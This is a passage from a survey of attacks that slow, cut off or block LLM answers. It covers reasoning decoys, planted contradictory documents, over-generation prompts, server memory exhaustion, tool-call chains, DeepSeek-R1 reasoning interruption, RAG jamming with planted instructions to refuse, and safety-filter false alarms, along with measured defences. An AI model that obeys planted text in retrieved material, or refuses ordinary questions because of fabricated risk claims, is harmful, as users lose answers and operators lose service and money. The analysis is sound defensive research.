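Three commercial and open guard models, which screen input for injections, flagged none of the decoys, which is unsurprising because a maths problem contains nothing harmful. Filtering the retrieved text with another language model brought reasoning back to roughly its normal length for the decoys that Kumar and colleagues had woven into the page. But the filter also removed facts that the question needed, and accuracy on MuSR dropped from 60% to 30% (40% in the paper's text). Paraphrasing the retrieved text also shortened the reasoning, with a smaller loss of accuracy. Both defences therefore make some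 answers faster but wrong, which doesn't help the user. Kumar and colleagues suggest setting the amount of reasoning from the user's question alone, since the attacker doesn't control it.

### Contradictions that the model tries to resolve

An attacker can lengthen reasoning without posing a separate puzzle. In *CODE*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) planted one document per question in the store of a retrieval-based assistant. Each document contains several statements about the subject of the question, a rule about how many of them are true, and evidence that contradicts the rule. The model keeps returning to the conflict, which nothing in the document can resolve. The attacker must be able to query the assistant and add documents to its store, and must guess each question in advance. Under these conditions, the assistant retrieved the planted document every time.

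Zhang and colleagues tested five commercial models on 200 numerical questions from each of two datasets. On the HotpotQA questions, average reasoning length rose from 447 to 3,376 tokens for GPT-5.1 and from 2,252 to 55,665 for Qwen-Plus. The higher Qwen-Plus average is more than twice the 25,000-token reserve that OpenAI suggests, so an assistant with that limit might run out of tokens before it answers.

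They average the slowdown in two ways, and the results are far apart. With n questions, the factors are

$$F_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_i r_{\text{attack},i}}{\sum_i r_{\text{clean},i}}, \qquad F_{\text{task}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{r_{\text{attack},i}}{r_{\text{clean},i}}$$

Suppose one question goes from 100 tokens to 2,000 and another from 2,000 to 4,000. The pooled factor is 6,000/2,100, or about 2.9, while the task average is (20 + 2)/2 = 11. The pooled factor was 24.7 for Qwen-Plus and 7.6 for GPT-5.1, and the task averages were 43.5 and 13.2. The pooled factor is the right one for predicting a bill. The task average better reflects the experience of someone asking a single question, though a few very short clean runs can inflate it.

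Accuracy didn't fall, and on HotpotQA it rose for all five models, from 50% to 75% for DeepSeek-R1. This is probably because one of the planted statements contained the reference answer. The result therefore shows only that an attacker who knows the right answer can slow a model down without reducing its accuracy.

Telling models to reason briefly and filtering retrieved documents each reduced the slowdown for every model, but neither eliminated it. For DeepSeek-R1, the slowdown factor fell from 20.8 to between 5.3 and 14.6, depending on the defence.

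Zhang and colleagues' results tables and Kumar and colleagues' main results contain token counts but no waiting times. Han, Wu and Chen (2026) measured time in *Overthink-Triggered Slowdown Attacks on LVLM-Based Robotic Systems*. They added readable signs to road scenes seen by a robot's camera and tested three models that process images and text together. The attacker needed only to place the sign and watch how the system behaved. The worst sign made a model take 6.96 times as long, and a printed version still reached 4.74 times. In a moving vehicle, a correct decision can be useless if it comes a few seconds late.

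### Output that doesn't stop

An attacker can also try to make the model unlikely to produce its stop token, so that the reply runs on until something else ends it. The attacker usually sends this kind of prompt directly, so the long reply goes back to the attacker.

*Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* compares two automated ways of finding short prefixes with this effect. Both work only by querying the model, though the attacker knows how it divides text into tokens. The benchmark's main measure, the over-generation factor, is

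$$\text{OGF} = \frac{L}{C}$$

where L is the number of tokens in the reply and C is the size of the context window. A second measure, the stall rate, is the share of runs that reach the generation cap without a stop token. In 1,000 runs per model, the stronger attack raised the stall rate of Phi-3-mini, a small open model from 2024, from 2.3% to 46%. Its average over-generation factor went from 0.66 to 2.70.

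The over-generation factor divides a reply's length by the model's context window. It doesn't measure slowdown because it doesn't account for how long the reply would be without an attack. For Phi-3-mini, the attack made the average reply about 4.1 times as long. The factor also works poorly for current models. GPT-6 Astra's output limit is about an eighth of its context window, so its factor can't exceed about 0.12, however much an attack harms the operator.

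The benchmark's timings are more useful. For Llama-2-7B, the attack multiplied the average reply length by 5.6 and the average time by 7.3, from about 40 seconds to 289. The faster growth in time is consistent with each token taking longer to generate as the key-value cache grows, though times varied enormously between runs. All the models were small and already old when tested, and the 13-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model never stalled, so the benchmark is mainly of historical interest as evidence about which models are vulnerable.

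*ThinkTrap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) attacks commercial services that return only text. Its search repeatedly adjusts a 20-token prompt to make the reply longer, using only the length of each reply as a guide. Li and colleagues tested it against eight models in mid-2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and counted a prompt as successful if it drew more than about 4,000 tokens. The search against DeepSeek-R1 used 10,000 tokens and cost around two cents, and the most expensive search described cost 44 cents. The paper reports reply lengths as a share of a 4,096-token cap, not relative to a run without the attack, so its results for these services don't give a slowdown factor. Prompts tuned on one model mostly drew fewer than 800 tokens from unrelated models, but they often worked on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 examples.

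Attacks can also lengthen a reasoning model's output by making it repeatedly express doubt. Miao, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Chatter Attack*, add a 20-token prefix that makes a reply begin with a phrase of doubt, and tune the prefix so that the doubt persists. Their main version needs the model's internals, which anyone can download for an open model. A second version works by repeated queries, but its scoring still uses the probabilities of individual tokens. Li and colleagues point out that popular services usually don't return these.

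On simple arithmetic word problems, the main attack lengthened the replies of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model from 424 tokens to 13,346, a factor of 31.5. Average time rose from 4.7 to 105.4 seconds, a factor of 22. For QwQ-32B, a larger model, length and time each rose by a factor of only about three. The 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 99% to 70%, mainly because replies hit the generation cap before reaching an answer.

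These measurements also show why token counts can't replace measurements of waiting time. On another set of maths questions, the two versions of the attack made the 7-billion-parameter model produce nearly the same number of tokens, 7,429 and 7,338. The 7,338-token replies took 87.5 seconds on average, while the 7,429-token replies took 67.3.

Miao and colleagues ran four versions of the OverThink decoys on the same arithmetic problems. The 7-billion-parameter model's replies grew by a factor of two at most, and gpt-oss-20b's by 3.4. Kumar and colleagues reported much larger increases, but they tested large commercial models with retrieved articles rather than small open models with maths questions. This suggests that the slowdown depends on the combination of attack, model and task.

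### When other people's requests slow down

Whether long replies harm anyone except the person who requested them depends on the server. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, argue that on modern systems they mostly don't. With continuous batching, a request that never ends blocks only its own place in the batch. Let B be the number of places and T_prefill the time the server needs to read the hostile prompt. If memory is plentiful and the server isn't too busy, the extra wait before another user's first token is on average at most

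$$\frac{T_{\text{prefill}}}{B}$$

This bound doesn't depend on the length of the hostile reply. In a test with Qwen3-8B and a batch size of 16, where hostile requests made up between half and three quarters of the traffic, ordinary users waited only about 3 to 6% longer for their first token, and the gap between later tokens grew by about 7%.

A server can slow down for everyone when its cache memory runs out. Wang and colleagues studied vLLM, a widely used open serving system, in its default configuration, which admits requests in order of arrival. If the request at the head of the queue needs more cache memory than is free, every request behind it waits, even those that would fit. When the server suspends running requests, it later has to recompute or reload their caches. That work grows with the length of the suspended request, but an attacker can trigger it with only a few extra tokens.

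The paper's own attack keeps the server's memory close to full. The attacker is an ordinary customer who can't see the server's internals and estimates memory use from the timing of replies. To learn how timing relates to memory use, the attacker needs matching hardware beforehand. With plain-text prompts on a single GPU, ordinary users' average wait for a first token rose from 0.15 to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B. The abstract gives these increases as 75 to 742 times the normal wait. The waits in seconds are more informative than the ratios, which are large mainly because the normal wait is so short.

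Wang and colleagues call earlier attacks on the model largely ineffective against other users, but their main results are more mixed. One older method, which ignores the server's state, raised the wait to 10.6 seconds on Gemma3-12B and 13.3 seconds on a DeepSeek model, where it did better than their own plain-text attack. Another older method had almost no effect. It seems more likely that long replies delay other users only when memory runs short, and that some older attacks cause this shortage by accident.

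That would also explain what Miao and colleagues saw on a vLLM server that received 20 requests a minute. When one query in ten was hostile, the time to first token doubled or tripled and requests piled up. Their server-side averages combine hostile and ordinary requests, but a long reply can't delay its own first token, so the rise must come from queueing or competition for the hardware.

Li and colleagues made a private server fail by sending ten prompts a minute to an 8-billion-parameter model running on four consumer graphics cards. Each prompt tied up the server for about four minutes, so prompts arrived much faster than the server could finish them. After the 80th prompt, memory ran out and many requests failed or timed out. Their introduction describes a different set-up, with 16 Ascend processors, five requests a minute and responses up to 100 times slower. They describe no separate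 group of ordinary users in either case. The four-card test ran on a general-purpose software library, not a dedicated serving system, so it is weak evidence of how a well-run commercial service would perform.

Better scheduling helps against overload attacks. When Li and colleagues gave each request a fixed quota of tokens per turn and then sent it to the back of the queue, a single attacker no longer brought the service down, but several at once could still clog the queue, and honest users with long tasks had to wait longer. Wang and colleagues expect that a memory quota for each customer, or a rule that lets small requests pass a blocked one, would weaken their attack. Spreading the model over eight GPUs neutralised the attack. No one ran these overload tests on a large commercial service, because real users would have suffered, and how well such services isolate customers from one another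 is still unknown.

| Study | Attacker's access | Models | Tokens | Waiting time | Other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Plants text in retrieved material; queries the target or a similar model | Nine reasoning models, three coding agents | Reasoning up to 46× | Not in main results | Not in main results |
| Zhang and colleagues | Adds documents to the store; queries | Five commercial models | Reasoning 5.3× to 24.7× | Not in results tables | Not measured |
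| Han and colleagues | Places signs in the camera's view | Three image-and-text models | Longer replies | Up to 7.0× | Not measured |
| *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* | Queries, known tokeniser | Small open models | 1.9× to 5.6× | 1.7× to 7.3× | Not measured |
| Li and colleagues | Queries only | Eight models, plus private servers | Up to a 4,096-token cap | Rose until a private server failed | No separate group |
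| Miao and colleagues | Model internals, or queries | Three open models | Up to 31.5× | Up to 22× | First token 2× to 3× later, all traffic together |
| Wang and colleagues | Ordinary customer account | Three open models | Not the target | First token 68× to 742× later | Measured separately |

Wang and colleagues' figures also allow a rough estimate of how long a user would wait for extra tokens. Without an attack, their server took about 35 milliseconds per token for Qwen3-8B. At that speed, the 6,580 extra reasoning tokens that a generic decoy caused o1 to produce would take nearly four minutes. A faster service would shorten the wait proportionally.

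### Agents that keep calling tools

Attackers can also add work for agents by triggering extra tool calls, since each call brings another round of reasoning. Kumar and colleagues warn that a decoy can prolong or restart steps such as inspecting files, running code and revising it. They also describe OTORA, another group's 2026 attack, which first triggers excessive tool calls and then lengthens the reasoning around them.

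The cost of a long chain grows faster than the number of calls, because the model rereads the whole lengthening input after each one. If the first input has n tokens and each call adds d more, the model reads this many input tokens over k calls:

$$kn + d\,\frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

With a starting input of 5,000 tokens and 1,000 tokens per result, five calls use 35,000 input tokens in total and fifty calls use 1,475,000, about 42 times as many. At GPT-6 Astra's input price, the five calls cost $0.35 and the fifty cost $14.75, before any discount for repeated input. A limit on the number of rounds, such as Anthropic's default of ten, stops such a chain, but a limit on the output of a single request doesn't, because each reply can be short.

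### When a bigger bill becomes a loss of service

In most of the token-counting studies, the answer still arrives and is usually right, so it matters who pays for the extra tokens. Kumar and colleagues note that many chat products are free or have a flat price, so the operator pays for the extra reasoning. An indirect attacker pays nothing after planting the text, while a direct attacker pays for each long reply unless the service has a free tier.

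The total cost grows less than the reasoning does, because input and answers cost money too. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, the token counts that Kumar and colleagues measured for o1 on FreshQA would cost about 10 cents per question without the decoy and 44 cents with it. The reasoning grew 13-fold but the cost would grow only about fourfold, because the long Wikipedia article was already expensive to process. On SQuAD, which has short paragraphs, the cost would rise from about one cent to 38 cents, a factor of 34.

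How soon the extra cost exhausts an operator's spending limit depends on how many questions the attack reaches. Suppose the operator's daily budget is h times its normal bill, an attack multiplies the cost of an affected question by C, and a share s of the day's questions retrieve the planted text. The whole bill then grows by a factor of 1 + s(C − 1), and the money runs out before the end of the day if

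$$s > \frac{h-1}{C-1}$$

If the budget is twice the normal bill, an attacker with the FreshQA cost factor of about 4.2 has to reach 31% of all questions to exhaust it, which is hard with one poisoned page. With the SQuAD factor of 34, 3% is enough. Users lose only time if the attack stays below the threshold, but above it the assistant stops for everyone until the budget resets, including people whose questions had nothing to do with the planted text.

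Rate limits work in the same way over a shorter period. A provider that caps an operator's tokens per minute will reject or delay further requests once a few long runs have used up the allowance, and service returns a minute later. An attack that is harmless on average can still cause short outages if affected questions arrive together. When the allowance is personal, one user bears the loss. A programmer whose coding plan includes a fixed amount of usage may run out by midweek after working in a repository with a poisoned README, even if every program the agent wrote passed its tests.

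## Answers that are cut off or empty

Operators usually guard against long replies and large bills by limiting tokens, tool calls or time. These limits can also cut off an answer, so the user may get half a table, code missing its last line or an empty screen. An attacker can cause the same failures without reaching any limit, by getting the model to stop early or by breaking the format that the next program expects.

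### When reasoning uses up the limit

Reasoning and answer usually share one output limit, so if the limit is C, the reasoning takes r tokens and a full answer needs a tokens, the whole answer arrives only when

$$r + a \le C$$

If an operator sets the token limit C at 8,000, no reply can take much more than 4 minutes 40 seconds at 35 milliseconds per token, the speed implied by Wang and colleagues' figures for Qwen3-8B. If injected text makes the model spend 7,900 of those tokens on reasoning, 100 remain for the answer, or roughly 75 words. That is enough to give ACME's cash flow but not a table of it by quarter. If the reasoning uses all 8,000 tokens, the user gets no answer.

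| Output limit | Longest delay | Left for the answer after 7,900 reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 2 min 20 s | None |
| 8,000 | 4 min 40 s | 100 |
| 16,000 | 9 min 20 s | 8,100 |
| 32,000 | 18 min 40 s | 24,100 |

A limit of 16,000 tokens would leave room for this answer, but a stronger decoy could then keep the user waiting for over nine minutes. The tuned decoy that Kumar and colleagues used against GPT-5 used up 15,500 reasoning tokens on average, so even 16,000 would leave little room for an answer.

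Tests on ordinary traffic can make a high token limit seem to have little downside, because models rarely use the extra allowance in normal use, but an attacker's text can make them use all of it. In one experiment from *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens improved 197 of 512 answers and made none worse. In another, raising it from 1,024 to 4,096 improved no answers, made one of 1,319 worse and increased average use by only 2.9 tokens.

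Models also reach their output limits when there is no attack, so a count of empty replies is little evidence of an attack without a baseline from clean inputs. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), which gave models a graduate economics exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its output limit on three of six pilot calls. On the medical questions in *Medmarks* (2026), the worst-affected model hit a 32,000-token limit 13% of the time.

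*The Copy Ceiling* (O'Hare, 2026) gives the most detailed account. O'Hare tested an assistant that adds extracts from a knowledge base to each question. With a limit of 1,536 tokens, 42 of 234 replies (17.9%) came back empty because the model was still reasoning when it ran out. In an earlier set of runs, the share of empty replies was between 36% and 50%. Raising the limit to 4,096, with one retry at 8,192, cut the share to between 1.8% and 5.4%. Under attack, however, a request that exhausted both attempts would use 12,288 tokens, eight times the original limit, and still return nothing. O'Hare believes that longer or noisier prompts lead to longer reasoning, though he ran no analysis by prompt length. If he is right, an attacker may be able to cause empty replies by adding irrelevant text, without needing a difficult puzzle.

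He also recommends counting empty replies separately from wrong ones. Suppose 18 of 100 replies are empty and 74 of the other 82 are correct. The assistant scores 90% on the questions it answered, but only 74% of users got what they asked for.

Another remedy is to reserve some tokens for the answer. *CaseScope* (2026), a benchmark of pathology diagnoses, let models reason for up to 4,096 tokens. If a model hadn't finished by then, the benchmark inserted a sentence telling it that time was short, closed the reasoning and allowed up to 512 more tokens for an answer. One method in *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) sends the unfinished reasoning back to the model with a request for its best answer and its confidence in it. Both methods limit the delay and avoid an empty reply. But under attack, the unfinished reasoning may be mostly about the planted puzzle, and the forced answer may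 then be a guess, which is arguably worse than a blank.

### Interrupted reasoning in DeepSeek-R1

The best-known experiments on empty answers concern DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model released in January 2025. It normally writes its reasoning, then a marker that ends the reasoning, then the answer. Researchers found two ways to disrupt this sequence.

One attack feeds a model's own reasoning on an arithmetic problem back to it as a prompt, and the model sometimes reasons again and then stops without answering. Early versions needed long word problems and sometimes more than 5,000 tokens. Cui, Cai and Wang (2025), in *Token-Efficient Prompt Injection Attack*, got the same effect from simple arithmetic problems and used another language model to shorten the texts to about 60% of their length. They called this a reasoning interruption attack. They tested 25 texts for each of the four arithmetic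 operations and 25 more from word problems, trying each text three times. The shortened subtraction texts worked best, producing empty answers in 49 of 75 tries (65.33%). Shortening made the multiplication and division texts much less effective.

These tests left out the user's question because Cui and colleagues reasoned that it would hardly matter next to the much longer attack text. *Practical Reasoning Interruption Attacks on Reasoning Large Language Models* (Cui and Zuo, 2025) reports a later test that makes this assumption look doubtful. One attack text, cut to 723 tokens, worked reliably on its own but failed when an ordinary question came before it. Since injected text always arrives alongside someone's question, the 65% figure probably overstates what a short planted passage could do.

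The two papers also disagree about the cause. Cui and colleagues suspected that the model emitted the end-of-reasoning marker too early, while Cui and Zuo concluded that it never emitted the marker. When Cui and Zuo asked the model to continue the reasoning from a run that had ended with no answer, it produced nothing. When they added the marker to the end of the same reasoning, the model wrote a coherent answer.

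Cui and Zuo then built an attack that exploits the opposite fault. Their injected text, only 109 tokens long, leads the model to emit the marker almost as soon as it starts reasoning. The interface treats everything after the marker as the answer, so the rest of the reasoning appears in the visible reply. The text also poses an open-ended problem to make that reasoning long. At the time, DeepSeek's limit applied only to the answer, with a default of 4,000 tokens, so the misplaced reasoning could use it up and leave the user with several pages of working and no result.

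The tests used 50 questions from each of three datasets, on DeepSeek's own service and on a copy hosted by the cloud platform Volcano Engine. In the best conditions for the attack, an average of 96.33% of replies lacked the correct answer. This figure includes replies to questions that the model would have got wrong anyway, so it differs from the loss that the counterfactual test measures. The two services recognised different markers, and an attacker had to know which one the target used. A lower answer limit made the attack more effective.

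As a defence against the first attack, Cui and colleagues suggest starting the model's reply with a single character, such as a space, which they found usually restored normal answers. Cui and Zuo propose scanning replies for stray markers and telling the model in the system prompt to ignore them. The scan seems more dependable than the instruction because it doesn't rely on the model to obey.

DeepSeek has since changed the token limit that the second attack exploited. In DeepSeek's guide to its reasoning model, the limit covers reasoning and the answer together and defaults to 32,000 tokens. A version of DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference gives a default of 64,000 with reasoning on and 128,000 at the highest effort. The guide lists the limit as an ordinary setting, not a security fix, but a larger limit gives spilled reasoning far more room to reach an answer. It also lets an attacker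 use up more tokens, and 64,000 tokens at 35 milliseconds each take 37 minutes. Neither paper tested its attack on any other model, so the success rates are weak evidence about current systems.

### Planting an early stop

In principle, an attacker could end a reply at once by making the model emit the stop token. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this with program code in *When LLMs Copy to Think*. Models that analyse code tend to repeat names from it in their reasoning ("Looking at the variable..."). If an attacker gives a function a carefully chosen name, the model may copy the name and then continue with whatever text the name makes likely.

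Researchers tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using its internals to search for names that would trigger each effect. In the easiest setting, the name in the code didn't have to match the name in the model's reasoning, and every effect they tried worked, including an early stop. When the two names had to match, as they would in a real attack, the early stop and the early end of reasoning failed, but endless repetition and false refusals still worked. The researchers estimated that finding a name that worked across 25 different user instructions would take over 8,000 days of computation. An early stop from planted text has therefore been demonstrated, but this method does not yet make it a practical threat.

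A model that keeps repeating itself also returns an empty answer if it reaches the token limit before its conclusion. In *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025), a trigger in the question made models reconsider their reasoning over and over until they reached the limit. Without the trigger, the same models answered normally.

### Full windows and unfinished jobs

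The context window can also cut an answer short, because input and output share it. If the window holds W tokens and the input takes n, the reply can have at most the smaller of the output limit C and W − n. Suppose a company runs its own model with a window of 32,000 tokens and an output limit of 8,000. If the system prompt, conversation and question use 6,000 tokens and a planted document uses 20,000, only 6,000 remain for reasoning and the answer. The windows of the largest current models are much harder to fill. For GPT-6 Astra, the window starts to reduce the reply only when the input passes about 922,000 tokens.

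Many applications avoid cut-off replies by deleting or summarising the oldest messages when the context window is nearly full. This can do more damage. If the user said at the start that all figures must be in euros and a large amount of planted text pushes that message out, the model will write a complete, well-formed answer in dollars and cannot detect that anything is missing.

Agents have extra limits on rounds of tool use and on total time or tokens. Anthropic's sample code for long tasks sends up to five requests, each with up to ten rounds of the provider's own tools by default. If the task is still unfinished, the code returns the last response, which holds only the final part of the work. A program that doesn't keep the earlier responses will show the user only that part. Injected text that sets off unnecessary searches could use up these rounds. Strands Agents, a framework for building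 agents, reports separate stop reasons for the limit on a single model call, the token limits on the whole run and the limit on turns, so an operator can see which one ended the job.

An agent may also appear to have finished when it hasn't. Models often write short progress notes before the final answer, and OpenAI lets developers tag each message as commentary or as the final answer. The company warns that software that drops these tags may treat a progress note as the answer. The user would then receive only something like "I'll check the filings first."

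### When the next program can't read the reply

A truncated reply can stop the program that uses it, just as the disrupted formatting described in NIST's taxonomy can. For example, if a reply reaches the output limit partway through a tool call, the call is incomplete and the software has to repeat the request with a higher limit.

Some interfaces return a blank reply when the model's output is in the wrong format. Developers can ask DeepSeek's service to reply only in JSON, a format that programs can parse. If the model writes something else, the service replaces it with spaces and may still report a normal finish. Injected text that caused the model to answer in ordinary sentences could therefore leave the next program with a blank reply, even though the model wrote a full answer within its length limit.

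### Detecting an incomplete answer

The first thing to check is the finish status that comes with each reply. Anthropic's newer models have separate statuses for a full context window and for reaching the output limit, while OpenAI uses one status for both. OpenAI's *chat streaming* reference also lists a status for content that a filter removed. But several of the failures above have the same status as a normal ending.

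| What happened | Usual status | What else reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or answer reached the limit | Limit reached | Missing or broken ending |
| Context window filled during the reply | Window full, or limit reached | Missing or broken ending |
| Tool loop reached its round limit | Paused | Steps not yet done |
| Model emitted a stop token early | Normal ending | Missing parts |
| Application dropped earlier messages | Normal ending | Record of what it removed |
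| Service replaced non-JSON text with spaces | Normal ending | No text except spaces |

Even an honest model can return an empty reply with a normal ending. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes does this after a tool result, typically because the developer has added text after the result and the model treats its turn as over.

Two posts on OpenAI's developer forum describe further problems. In *Empty incomplete_details from GPT-5 with max_output_tokens*, a user set a limit of 200 tokens and got a cut-off response that the interface marked as complete. In *Silent failure when hitting max_output_tokens limit in Responses API*, a user got no text and found the cause only after noticing that every stalled reply had used exactly 2,048 tokens. These are single reports, but they suggest that operators should log token counts alongside the status, because a cluster of replies at the same round number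 is a good sign of a limit.

When a service streams a reply, the text appears on the screen as the model writes it, but the status comes at the end, where it is easy to miss. If the user's software times out first, it never receives the status. Anthropic recommends adding a visible notice to truncated text, which helps only if the software checks the status before storing or forwarding the reply.

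Software can also inspect the reply itself. Code with an unclosed bracket is incomplete, and so is a list introduced as five risks that contains only four. A developer can require certain headings or a fixed closing line, and reject replies that lack them. The closing line is less reliable under attack, since injected text might lead the model to write it early.

Prose is harder to check for missing content. A reader who asks for the risks in a contract will notice if the reply breaks off mid-word. But they don't know how many risks there are, so if the reply ends neatly after the fourth, they and any colleague who receives the summary by email may never learn that the fifth was a penalty for leaving early.

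### When half an answer is worse than none

Some partial answers are still useful. Someone who wanted ten restaurant suggestions can manage with seven, and the first half of an explanation may be all a student needed. In these cases each part makes sense without the rest, and the reader can see that more was coming.

A cut-off answer is most dangerous when the missing part would have limited or completed an earlier part. Suppose a user asks about the dose for 500 mg paracetamol tablets, and the reply ends after "one or two tablets every four hours", before giving the daily maximum. Those instructions allow twelve tablets in 24 hours, but the limit is eight. An empty reply would have been safer, because the user would have checked the packet.

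A software patch can have the same structure, removing an old security check in one file and adding its replacement in another. If the agent runs out of tokens between the two edits, the program may still run, but without any check. The usual protection is to have the agent work on a copy and to update the real program only after the whole patch has arrived and passed its tests. For written advice, the developer can ask the model to put warnings and limits before the instructions, so that a reply that stops early loses instructions, which is less dangerous than losing warnings.

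## Refusals and missing answers

A refusal usually arrives within seconds as a complete, well-formed reply, so it passes the checks that catch truncated answers. Attackers cause refusals by exploiting caution that developers built in. Models decline to answer when their sources look unreliable, and safety filters block whatever resembles harmful content. These failures are hard to fix because an operator can't simply switch that caution off.

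### One planted document among five

Shafran, Schuster and Shmatikov (2024), in *Machine Against the RAG*, coined the term jamming and tested whether a single planted document could keep a retrieval-based assistant from answering a particular question. Their attacker can add one document to the assistant's store and edit it repeatedly, but can't alter or remove other documents. The attacker can question the assistant and read its replies, but doesn't know which language model it runs on, how it ranks documents or how many it retrieves.

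The most demanding assumption is that the attacker knows the exact wording of the victim's question. Shafran and colleagues argue that this is realistic where software fills in standard questionnaires or sends a fixed set of questions. A business owner might use the attack to keep bad reviews out of AI-written summaries, and an employee might use it to hide customer complaints.

The assistant in the tests normally retrieved five documents per question, so the planted one competed with four others that the attacker might never have seen. Part of the planted document repeated the user's question, which made it look highly relevant. The rest was there to cause the refusal, and Shafran and colleagues produced it in three ways:

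- They wrote an explicit instruction to ignore the other documents and refuse.
- They asked another language model, GPT-4 Turbo, for a passage that would lead to a refusal. It typically claimed that the facts were uncertain or undisclosed.
- They ran an automated search that kept adjusting a short text, guided only by the assistant's replies. The result contained no instruction and looked like gibberish.

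The attacks aimed for three types of refusal. In one, the assistant says it lacks enough information. In another, it says answering might encourage harm. In the third, it says it can't provide false or misleading information.

Shafran and colleagues took 100 questions from Natural Questions, which draws on 2.6 million Wikipedia documents, and 100 from MS-MARCO, which draws on 8.8 million web documents. They tried two retrieval models. They counted a question as jammed if the assistant answered it before they planted the document but not afterwards, and used another language model to judge what counted as an answer. They left out questions that the assistant couldn't answer beforehand, so the rates below overstate the share of all questions lost.

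| Model | Questions jammed by the optimised text |
|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 58–72% |
| Llama-2 13B | 51–60% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 44–73% |
| Vicuna 7B | 41–54% |
| Vicuna 13B | 31–50% |
| Mistral 7B | 28–45% |

Each range covers both datasets, both retrieval models and all three types of refusal. The assistant retrieved the planted document for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for any other question, so an attacker trying to block answers on a whole subject would need many documents.

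The explicit instruction jammed up to 90% of questions, but it depends on a model that obeys commands in retrieved text. GPT-4 Turbo's passages jammed between 1% and 53%. (It sometimes declined to write one, on the grounds that it shouldn't create content designed to trigger a refusal.)

### How far the 2024 results carry over

An optimised text rarely worked on a model other than the one it was tuned on. Texts moved from one of the six small models to another jammed between 0% and 19% of questions, and on eight larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, they jammed at most 13%. Shafran and colleagues also tuned texts directly on commercial models, using a shorter search and only ten questions. These texts jammed three questions on GPT-4o mini, one on GPT-4o and three on Gemini 1.5 Flash, too few to rank the models.

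They also found that models with higher safety scores were more vulnerable to jamming. Llama-2 7B had the best overall score on DecodingTrust, a benchmark that covers toxicity and privacy among other things, and was the easiest to jam. They attribute this to such scores partly rewarding reluctance to produce unsafe output, which the attack exploits. But the comparison covers only three 7-billion-parameter models, and the Mistral score came from a modified version of the model. Rankings on other safety benchmarks showed no consistent relationship with jamming. These results are good evidence that safety scores don't measure resistance to jamming, but they only weakly support the claim that raising the score makes a model easier to jam.

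All these models date from 2024 or earlier. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested the same three methods on GPT-4o mini and allowed the attacker several texts per question. On five standard question sets, explicit instructions caused refusals for 68% to 100% of the targeted questions, model-written passages for 62% to 99%, and optimised texts for 35% to 80%.

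Adding more documents with the correct answers to the databases lowered the refusal rate to at most 13% with a medium expansion and at most 5% with a large one. In the standard Natural Questions database, most questions retrieve only one text with the right answer, which leaves room for planted texts. ACME's cash flow may appear in a single internal report, so a company's private assistant is probably more vulnerable than one that answers questions about famous events.

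In *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with one planted document per question. On Natural Questions, the 2024 search method still jammed 64% of questions with Llama-3 8B. With GPT-5.2, it jammed 20% to 25% of questions, depending on the dataset. Screening new documents for injected instructions reduced this to 5% to 7%.

Their own attack, TabooRAG, did much better. Its document gives a fabricated reason why discussing the subject of the question would be risky, such as a made-up protective order, and contains no instructions or gibberish. The model then refuses by its own criteria. The attacker develops the document on their own model and never queries the target. The attack made GPT-5.2 refuse 69% to 95% of questions, and 68% to 76% with the same filter applied. On Natural Questions, the assistant retrieved the document for 82% of questions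 and refused 76%, so it refused nearly every time it retrieved the document.

Unlike the 2024 texts, these documents worked on models they weren't tuned for, causing refusals for 42% to 85% of questions. *When Safety Becomes a Vulnerability* attributes this to developers training their models to refuse the same kinds of request. That may be only part of the explanation, because readable prose would presumably work on other models better than gibberish even without this shared training. The main results depend heavily on one model, because GPT-5.2 both wrote the documents and judged the refusals, although people checked its judgements.

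### False alarms in safety filters

A safety filter can also refuse a request that the model would have answered. In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025) studied how an attacker could cause such false alarms through a user's prompt template. This template is stored text that the user's software adds to every request. An attacker could alter it through a software flaw or trick the user into adopting a doctored one. The filter then rejects nearly everything that user asks, while other users notice nothing.

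They considered four threat models. In the first, the attacker knows the filter's internal parameters. In the second, the attacker can only send the filter text and see its response. In the third, the attacker tampers with the examples used to fine-tune a model so that it learns to refuse proper requests. In the fourth, the tampered model refuses only when a trigger phrase appears, and the attacker puts that phrase in the template.

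The test requests included general questions, programming tasks and maths problems that the filters normally accept. The table gives the share of requests rejected under attack, using text that works across all the task types. In the first two rows, the attacker's text comes at the end of the request.

| What the attacker can do | Llama Guard 3 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| See the filter's parameters | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
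| Only send queries | 85% | 53% | 16% |
| Poison the fine-tuning data | Not tested | 57% | 2% |
| Poison the data and insert a trigger | Not tested | 78% | 13% |

Llama Guard 3 is a separate filter model, while the GPT models refuse because of their own safety training. The text inserted to trigger Llama Guard 3 averaged about 40 characters when the attacker could see the model's parameters and 12 when they couldn't. The text didn't need to contain an obviously harmful request, and Llama Guard 3 rejected 98% of requests even when Zhang, Xiong and Mao banned a list of toxic words from it.

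The position of the text mattered more. With the text at a random place in the request, the original Llama Guard rejected 54% of requests, version 2 rejected 80% and version 3 rejected 84%, so newer versions were more vulnerable. Short requests were also easier to block than long ones.

GPT-4o was much more resistant, and text tuned on Llama Guard 3 blocked only 0.7% of GPT-4o's requests. Zhang, Xiong and Mao suggest that reasoning makes GPT-4o less sensitive to meaningless text, but they didn't test this. The paper's introduction gives 78% as ChatGPT's rejection rate after fine-tuning on 20 poisoned examples, but that figure is for GPT-3.5 with the trigger phrase present.

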